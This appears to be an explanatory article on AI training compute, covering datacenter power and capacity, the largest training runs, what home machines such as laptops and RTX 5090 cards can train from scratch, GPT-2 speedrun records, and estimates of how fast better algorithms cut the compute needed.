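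Colossus 2 leads in computing but not in electrical power. The next table combines Epoch AI's November 2026 power ranking with the computing estimates in its datacenter database.

| Site | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 850 |
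| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

The New Carlisle datacenter needs about 50% more power for the same computing, probably because it runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's latest. A limit on datacenter power would therefore allow more computing with some chips than with others.

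### The largest training runs

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times as much, or about a fourfold increase a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

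Estimates for 2026 models are less certain. Some outside analysts estimate that the largest used about 10^27 FLOP, based on the hardware the developers probably had. A cluster with the capacity of 200,000 H100s, training at 8 bits and 40% utilization for three months, would perform about 1.2 × 10^27. When developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. This method is weak for comparing models trained with different techniques, because a better technique raises scores just as more compute does.

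At 8 bits and 40% utilization, the whole of Colossus 2 could perform 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 15 times as much as Grok 4's training took. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month at 16 bits. Colossus 2 has about three times the capacity that Fairwater Atlanta had at the time of that calculation, so it could complete about 70 a month.

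Training compute has grown faster than the largest site partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for more than a year is likely to fall behind one who starts later with better methods. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

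The most capable model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI very likely used less to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to more effective post-training. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still match the old performance.

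In an example from Epoch AI, a company that spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result after cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more specially prepared training problems. It was under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

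Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Further growth in post-training would then raise the total as well. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Still, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Matching a leading model therefore takes less compute than the largest run of the same date.

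Even the largest final training run accounts for only part of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. They made up 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models the companies never released.

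Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. As a contrast, the article cites Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect it lacked those rivals' improvements in method.

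These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of computation may be higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so get fewer operations per dollar. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, reaching the frontier probably takes several times the compute of the run that produces the finished model, though someone who already knows what works can skip much of the extra compute.

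### Could a cluster reach 10^23 FLOP/s?

The LessWrong estimate for a future cluster, 10^23 FLOP/s, equals about 100 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, or about 90 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that level around spring 2030. If it grew 2.3-fold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's simulations, it would reach that level in late 2031. If 10^23 is an 8-bit speed, half as many chips would be enough, and a site doubling every seven months would have them in the second half of 2029.

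Running 100 million H100-equivalents would take about 85 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's 850 watts each. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 GW. Building 100 million H100-equivalents would cost about $3.2 trillion at Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing.

If chip efficiency keeps improving at 28% a year, the long-run rate Epoch AI uses for AI chips, the power requirement falls to about 33 GW by spring 2030. The announced sites suggest slightly faster progress. Hyperion is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and use 1,632 MW, or about 440 watts each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 2.9 million H100-equivalents on 1.4 GW for a site in Michigan in late 2028, or about 480 watts each. If efficiency improves by 28% a year from Hyperion's level, the requirement is about 25 GW in 2030. But H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, and Nvidia's next generation improves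 more at 8 bits than at 16, so the 16-bit requirement would be higher.

No datacenter on that scale is under construction. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned datacenters, Fairwater Wisconsin, is due to reach 2.3 GW in 2028. The five largest together would have about 9 GW. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so there is still time to start a large enough one for 2030, but it would have to be more than ten times the size of any on the list.

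Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the first constraint and chip production the second.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW. The larger run would take about 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

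According to the study, campuses of 1 to 5 GW are likely by 2030. A developer that linked distant datacenters might have 2 to 45 GW, with a best guess of about 8 GW. A 10^23 FLOP/s cluster would draw 25 to 33 GW, which is within this range but three to four times the best guess. At 40% utilization, it could perform the projected run's 2 × 10^29 FLOP in under two months, which is faster than the run requires.

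Chips were less of an obstacle. In the study's central projection, manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The possible limits from data and processing delays were higher still. The supply of text, images and video would allow runs of at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP, and probably far more. The delays that build up when a model must process one batch of data after another would become a barrier only above about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

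Construction has moved quickly since then. The study counted 3 GW of AI datacenters in North America at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW in the United States by 2030. The sites in Epoch AI's database, which are mostly American and hold only part of the world's AI chips, already total half that figure. New Carlisle has passed the lower bound for a 2030 campus four years early. Training compute is also growing faster, at a measured five times a year instead of the study's four.

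Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its *Our latest work* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. At that share, OpenAI would have 100 million H100-equivalents when the world total reached 670 million to 1 billion. This would happen around the end of 2029 if the total grew 2.6-fold a year. Even with the expected gains in efficiency, the world total would then need 170 to 330 GW. For comparison, US electricity generation averaged 477 GW in 2023.

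Electricity supply can't easily expand that fast. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build. But Epoch AI found that new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years, and that the wait to connect a power plant to the grid had reached five years. SpaceXAI avoided part of this delay by installing its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, but that is much harder to do for 30 GW than for 1 GW.

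A single 5 GW campus, the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030, would hold 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision it would run at about 1.5 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a fifth of the LessWrong figure or slightly less. Reaching 10^23 FLOP/s by then is conceivable only if one developer links many large sites for a single run.

By the mid-2030s, 10^23 FLOP/s looks much more attainable. To reach it in January 2035, the largest site would have to grow by only about 60% a year after Hyperion, and it would need about 8 GW if chips improve by 28% a year. A top-end laptop might reach 10^15 FLOP/s at roughly the same time, so the two "future" figures in the LessWrong estimate, which are eight orders of magnitude apart, describe the same period.

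## What one machine can train from scratch

Dividing a run's total FLOP by a machine's usable speed gives the time the run takes:

time = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

At 40% utilization, a laptop with a peak of 10^13 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^12 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^20 in a year of continuous training. A machine with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, which a top-end laptop might reach in the mid-2030s, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. The table shows how long these two machines and a cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, like Colossus 2, would each need to repeat three earlier training runs. All three use 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization.

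| Training run | FLOP | 10^13 FLOP/s laptop | 10^15 FLOP/s machine | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example | 7.5 × 10^22 | 600 years | 6 years | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 160,000 years | 1,600 years | 13 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 million years | 40,000 years | 13 days |

### How large a model a machine-year buys

The rule of six operations per parameter per token can be written as C = 6ND, where C is total compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A year on a given machine fixes C, so the owner has to choose between a larger model and more training text.

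When training time is fixed, a model that is too small or too large wastes compute. In *What's the strongest AI model you can train on a laptop*, Goedecke limited training to five minutes on a MacBook Pro. A model with 10,000 parameters stopped improving after thirty seconds because it was too small to learn English grammar. Large models processed text so slowly that they had barely begun to learn when time ran out.

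A common rule for the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from a 2022 DeepMind study usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the model trained to test the rule. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. At this ratio, a year on the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop is enough to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The 10^15 machine has a hundred times the compute, but because of the square root, its best model is only ten times as large, with about 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens.

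The best ratio depends on the training method and the data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. Its documentation page *Leaderboard* reports a measured optimum of 10.5 tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into numbers. If that ratio applied to the whole model, the laptop could train 1.4 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens in a year, which is not very different from the earlier result.

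Developers often train small models on far more text than either ratio suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run. The Commission's example has about 870 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a laptop-year would produce a model with only about 155 million parameters.

The text fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Goedecke estimates that ten million tokens take up about 50 megabytes, so 20 billion would need about 100 gigabytes (GB).

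### Memory can run out first

A machine also has to hold the model in memory while training it, which takes much more space than running the finished model. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy of the parameter used in most of the arithmetic
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which records how a change to the parameter would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small corrections
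- 8 bytes for two running averages that the Adam optimizer, the standard method for choosing the size of each correction, keeps from earlier steps

A billion parameters therefore need 16 GB. The table below applies the 20-token rule to a year's training on several machines and compares the memory each resulting model would need with what its machine has.

| Machine | FLOP in a year at 40% utilization | Model size (parameters) | Memory needed | Memory available |
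|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop (10^13 FLOP/s) | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.0 billion | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| DGX Spark workstation | 7.6 × 10^20 | 2.5 billion | 40 GB | 128 GB |
| Top Apple laptop (M5 Max) | 8.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 billion | 42 GB | 128 GB |
| Top gaming laptop | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.4 billion | 54 GB | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 desktop card | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 75 GB | 32 GB |

The ordinary laptop would have no memory left for its operating system. Memory limits the RTX 5090 to a model of at most 2 billion parameters, which it would finish training in about 66 days at 20 tokens per parameter. The owner could spend the rest of the year training the same model on more text, but with diminishing returns. The 10^15 FLOP/s machine would need about 160 GB of memory for its 10-billion-parameter model, more than any laptop listed earlier has.

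These figures also leave out the intermediate results that the training program keeps while working out the corrections. nanochat normally has each chip process 32 stretches of text at once, each 2,048 tokens long. With one of its larger models, this used up all 80 GB on an H100. The program can process 16 stretches at a time and add up the corrections from two rounds before changing the parameters. This technique, called gradient accumulation, gives nearly the same result. For chips with less memory, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) recommends halving the number repeatedly, down to one if necessary.

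The 16 bytes per parameter can shrink too. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average for most parameters where Adam keeps two, which saves up to 4 bytes. A program can also move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but then the chip spends more time waiting for it. These methods might fit a model two or three times as large onto a given card, but they don't make the card faster.

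### Why very long runs rarely pay

An owner could train a model for ten years instead of one, but someone who started later would probably overtake them, just as in a datacenter.

When the aim is to have the best possible model by a certain date, starting later shortens the run but lets it use slightly better chips and methods. If the run would last L years, a short delay of d years loses a fraction d/L of the training. If the useful work a machine does per second grows at a continuous rate g per year, the delay speeds up the remaining training by a fraction of about g × d. The gain exceeds the loss when L is more than 1/g, so the longest sensible run lasts 1/g years.

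Epoch AI estimates that better methods triple the useful work from each operation every year and that better chips multiply the operations per dollar by 1.35, for a combined factor of 4.05 a year. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so the longest sensible run is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months. Using the yearly improvement in laptop chips instead, about 30%, gives just under nine months.

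The same reasoning applies to finishing a fixed job as early as possible. If a job would take today's laptop 100 years, the fastest way to finish it, if these trends continue, is to wait about three and a half years, buy a new laptop and run the job on it for about nine months.

Epoch AI points out that a developer can raise the limit by adding new chips in the middle of a run. A laptop owner can do the same by copying a half-trained model onto a newer machine. The limit then depends only on progress in training methods and rises to about eleven months. Some new methods also work on a half-trained model, although changing the model's design often means starting again.

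A halt on AI development would probably slow the improvement in methods and make longer runs more attractive. If methods stopped improving while laptop chips continued to gain 30% a year, the longest sensible run would last almost four years. It would use about five times as much compute as a nine-month run, enough to train a model a little over twice the size. Running longer therefore adds less than a factor of ten in compute, so a machine-year is a reasonable measure of what a home machine can do.

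### The falling cost of GPT-2

The best evidence on small training runs comes from people retraining GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019. Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* puts the original cost at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each. The next table shows how the cost of training a model to that level has fallen since.

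| Run | Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| llm.c | 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, first record | January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, new training data | March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| nanochat, latest record found | 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

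llm.c is an earlier Karpathy program, and its figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The 1.65-hour record appears in RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the project from June. The $40 assumes the same rental price as for the other nanochat runs, about $3 an hour for each H100. Chips, software, training methods and data all contributed to the fall.

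A nanochat model counts as matching GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The record-setting model scored 0.2626, according to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. Scores vary between runs, so a single run can miss the target. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell below GPT-2's. A later version that took 1.80 hours beat GPT-2 by a wider margin, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

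The first nanochat record can also be used to check the time formula. The run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is again about half of each H100's 16-bit peak. The 40% assumption is therefore slightly cautious for a well-tuned program.

A model at this level can write grammatical English on any subject, but it knows little and often makes things up. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener.

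### A small GPT-2 in 77 seconds

The smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, is cheaper still to train. Karpathy's llm.c could train it in 90 minutes for $20 on eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Training took 45 minutes on eight H100s.

That 45-minute run became the starting point for the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to reach the same quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. The target is a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training, which means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, according to a copy of the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*. They must submit enough repeat runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

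By early 2025 the record time was 3 minutes, and the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced another record, set by an AI system that proposes changes, tests them and uses the results to choose its next experiment. The system cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

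Differences this small are meaningful only on the same hardware. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student team's record of 81.2 seconds. The previous record was officially about 81.8 seconds, but the same code took 85.9 seconds on another machine with eight H100s. The official time also excludes some preparation. In early 2025, translating the program into efficient instructions for the chips took about five minutes on the first run, longer than the training itself.

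A record time doesn't include the work of finding the method either. The student team tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimizer, the model's design and the training schedule, and most made the result worse. The change that worked took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds. METR notes that failed attempts like the team's don't appear in the record history, whether people or AI agents made them.

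### The same runs on one home machine

The "single machine" in many headlines about these runs is a server with eight H100s, not a home computer. Its peak speed of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s equals that of 38 RTX 5090 cards or 800 ordinary laptops. The chips alone cost about $240,000, based on the price of $30,000 each cited by Ho and colleagues, and they draw over 5 kilowatts.

The training programs can run on fewer chips, though. nanochat gives almost the same result on one chip as on eight, but takes eight times as long. Scaling the training time by each machine's peak speed gives a rough estimate for the home machines described earlier.

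| Run | Eight H100s (measured) | One H100 | RTX 5090 | 10^13 FLOP/s laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, June 2026 record | 77.5 seconds | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| Full GPT-2 level, January 2026, 16-bit | 3.04 hours | 1 day | 5 days | 3 months |
| Full GPT-2 level, March 2026 record | 1.65 hours | 13 hours | 2.6 days | 8 weeks |

The estimated home training times are probably too short. Contestants tuned these programs for the H100, and the fast attention software that nanochat uses works only on that generation of chips. On other chips, it uses a more general version. The fastest runs also do some arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and Apple's recent laptops have no fast mode for this. Home machines also have less memory, so the programs have to work in smaller batches. Training might take two or three times as long as estimated, but a GPT-2-level model would still be finished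 within a couple of weeks on the desktop card and within a year on the laptop.

A hobbyist, sdan, adapted an early version of the speedrun program and ran it on a single H100, reaching a loss of 3.278 after about five hours and 9.37 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, the run used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP at 39% utilization. An RTX 5090 would do that much work in a day, even without the improvements that later cut the H100's time to an estimated ten minutes.

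In *Cramming* (2022), Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein trained a version of BERT on a single graphics card in one day, without using any existing model. BERT is a Google model that fills in missing words and is useful for tasks such as sorting and comparing texts. They repeated the test on several cards, including the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. Their best results came close to the original BERT's on a standard set of language tests. Most changes to the model's design made little difference to quality unless they allowed the card to process more text in the day, which fits the view that compute was the main constraint.

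Cheap rental makes long training runs at home unattractive. A year on the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop does as much computation as about 88 hours on one H100, which would cost about $260 to rent. Goedecke notes about his own experiment that anyone who can afford a MacBook can afford half an hour on an H100. People would have much more reason to train on laptops if they couldn't rent datacenter chips, so a shortage of impressive laptop-trained models is weak evidence about what laptops can do.

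### Laptops and narrow tasks

Goedecke's five-minute laptop runs show how much a narrow subject helps. He first trained a model on Simple English Wikipedia. It learned grammar but not facts, and one sample began "Paris, France is a city in North Carolina." He then tried TinyStories, a collection of artificial short stories written at the reading level of a four-year-old. The stories use a small vocabulary and hardly any proper names, so a tiny model has much less to learn. After five minutes of training on the same laptop, the new model could write a mostly coherent story about a boy and his box.

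The best model had 1.8 million parameters and was trained on about 20 million tokens, or 11 per parameter. On stories outside its training data, its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 9.6 equally likely tokens. This figure isn't comparable to the small GPT-2's 27, because children's stories are far more predictable than web text.

Goedecke's run used about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a trillionth of Grok 4's training compute. It averaged around 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, well below the speed this comparison assumes for laptops. Goedecke found that the main delay was starting each small task on the graphics chip, so faster arithmetic barely helped. Gradient accumulation made his training about ten times slower. A larger model should use the chip better because each task contains more work.

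Owners of small machines can train larger models if they allow more time. In *Training a TinyStories-Style GPT Model from Scratch*, sergioperezcheco trained a 44-million-parameter model on an Apple M4 Mac mini, a small desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The project tested whether a personal machine could handle every step from preparing the data to generating text. The model was not meant to hold a conversation. By the 20-token rule, training a model of that size takes about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 16 hours on the 10^13 FLOP/s laptop.

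Small models can do more on tasks with exact rules. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described in *Less is More* (2025), has about 7 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. At each step, a small network updates its working notes, then uses them to improve the current solution. Reusing the same network many times gives the model much of the benefit of a deeper one without the extra parameters.

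After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and many shuffled versions of them, the model solved about 87% of a set of very hard puzzles. It also scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Many much larger language models of the time did worse. The Sudoku training took less than two days on one datacenter graphics card. The ARC training took about three days on four H100s and would take roughly two months on an RTX 5090. Memory would not be an obstacle, since 7 million parameters need only about 0.1 GB at 16 bytes each.

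But the Tiny Recursive Model can't process or generate language, and the version trained on Sudoku can't solve ARC puzzles. The ARC version was trained on example grids from the same puzzles Jolicoeur-Martineau later tested it on, so it would need more training to solve a new puzzle. A language model needs far more parameters and text because it has to learn about the world as well as how to solve problems. A model trained on a home machine can therefore match or beat much larger ones at a task with fixed rules and easily generated examples, but the most general models that machine can train from scratch in a year are closer to GPT-2 than to GPT-4.

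## How better algorithms cut the compute needed

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has fallen about a thousandfold since 2019, thanks to better chips, software, training methods and data. Faster chips speed up runs of any size, but better methods may help large runs far more than small ones. Someone training on a laptop could therefore gain much less from better methods than the rate of progress measured on the largest models suggests.

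Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10. More generally, if the old method uses C FLOP, the new one needs C / f(C) to match it, where f(C) is the gain at that scale. A "method" means everything except the amount of compute, including the model's design, the training text and the balance between parameters and tokens.

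Most estimates assume that f is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found that the largest gains of the past decade grow with the size of the training run.

### How fast the requirement has fallen

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D. The version fitted for the Chinchilla paper is:

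loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

A lower loss means better predictions. More parameters shrink the second term and more tokens shrink the third. The first term never shrinks, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Ho's team assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more useful by a percentage that compounds every year, and estimated the growth rates that best fitted the models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold.

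The calculation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill made this criticism, and Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that it is potentially devastating and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

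Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. A single test is no good for measuring long trends, because the best models soon score nearly full marks on it. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

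The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to k. It is five times a year using k from the first Llama generation, four times using the second, and twenty times using Llama 3.1. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the overall progress is attributed to better methods.

MIRI estimates that catch-up progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common tests. For each of a dozen scores on the index, MIRI found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 57.

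The individual lines imply that the compute needed falls by anywhere from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The range is so wide because some lines rest on only a few models released close together. A line drawn from Grok 4 to GPT-5 would have the same problem. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, and if that pace continued for a year, the requirement would fall 244 million-fold.

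A critic on LessWrong suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had made catching up look easier than it was. Excluding Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The critic's other objections are harder to test. Newer models may score well because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The critic still predicted that, by the same measure, there would be a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year.

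| What the estimate measures | Source | Fall in compute per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining, 2012–2023 | Ho's 2024 study | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Test scores of the most capable models | Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Test scores of the most efficient models | Ho and colleagues | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Catching up with a fixed score, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
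| All training, including post-training | Ho's personal guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The 2024 study's range is wider than the original because it comes from updated data. MIRI's range is for its overall forecast, which centres on a factor of 20 a year.

Some other estimates are closer to the lowest rate in the table. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models at a given level of performance and divides out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the result as about threefold a year, and also cites a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the price of running models is only indirect evidence about training them.

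*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It estimates that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Its figures show the whole gain in place by the first half of 2024, with no sign of shared progress afterwards. However, it leaves out reasoning models, which were the main advance of late 2024.

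*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hundredfold reduction takes about four years at the low end of that range and just over one at the high end.

Ho finds his own guess of tenfold a year a little suspicious. That rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the difference comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add synthetic text written for the tasks they care about. The rest may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

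### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold figure. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern part | What it does | Gain over the older version |
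|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Chooses the size of each correction | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Lets the network represent more complicated patterns | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Makes corrections larger or smaller as training goes on | under 1.05 |

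These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than multiplying them would suggest. If the gains multiplied, putting four old parts back into the model at once would have made it need 3.55 times as much compute. It needed only 1.33 times as much.

They found the same pattern with a longer list of changes, starting from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

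The likely reason is that the parts of a model suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare the tests to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T. Swapping a single part therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed to progress.

Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took figures from other studies. They allowed a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. Even if all these figures are right, the 22,000-fold estimate is still about 290 times larger than the gains at small scale.

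### Gains that grow with the run

To find out whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no amount of training can remove, and fitted a curve to what was left:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

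LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The curves imply that the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs.

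By contrast, most later improvements save about the same share of compute at every size tested. A Transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

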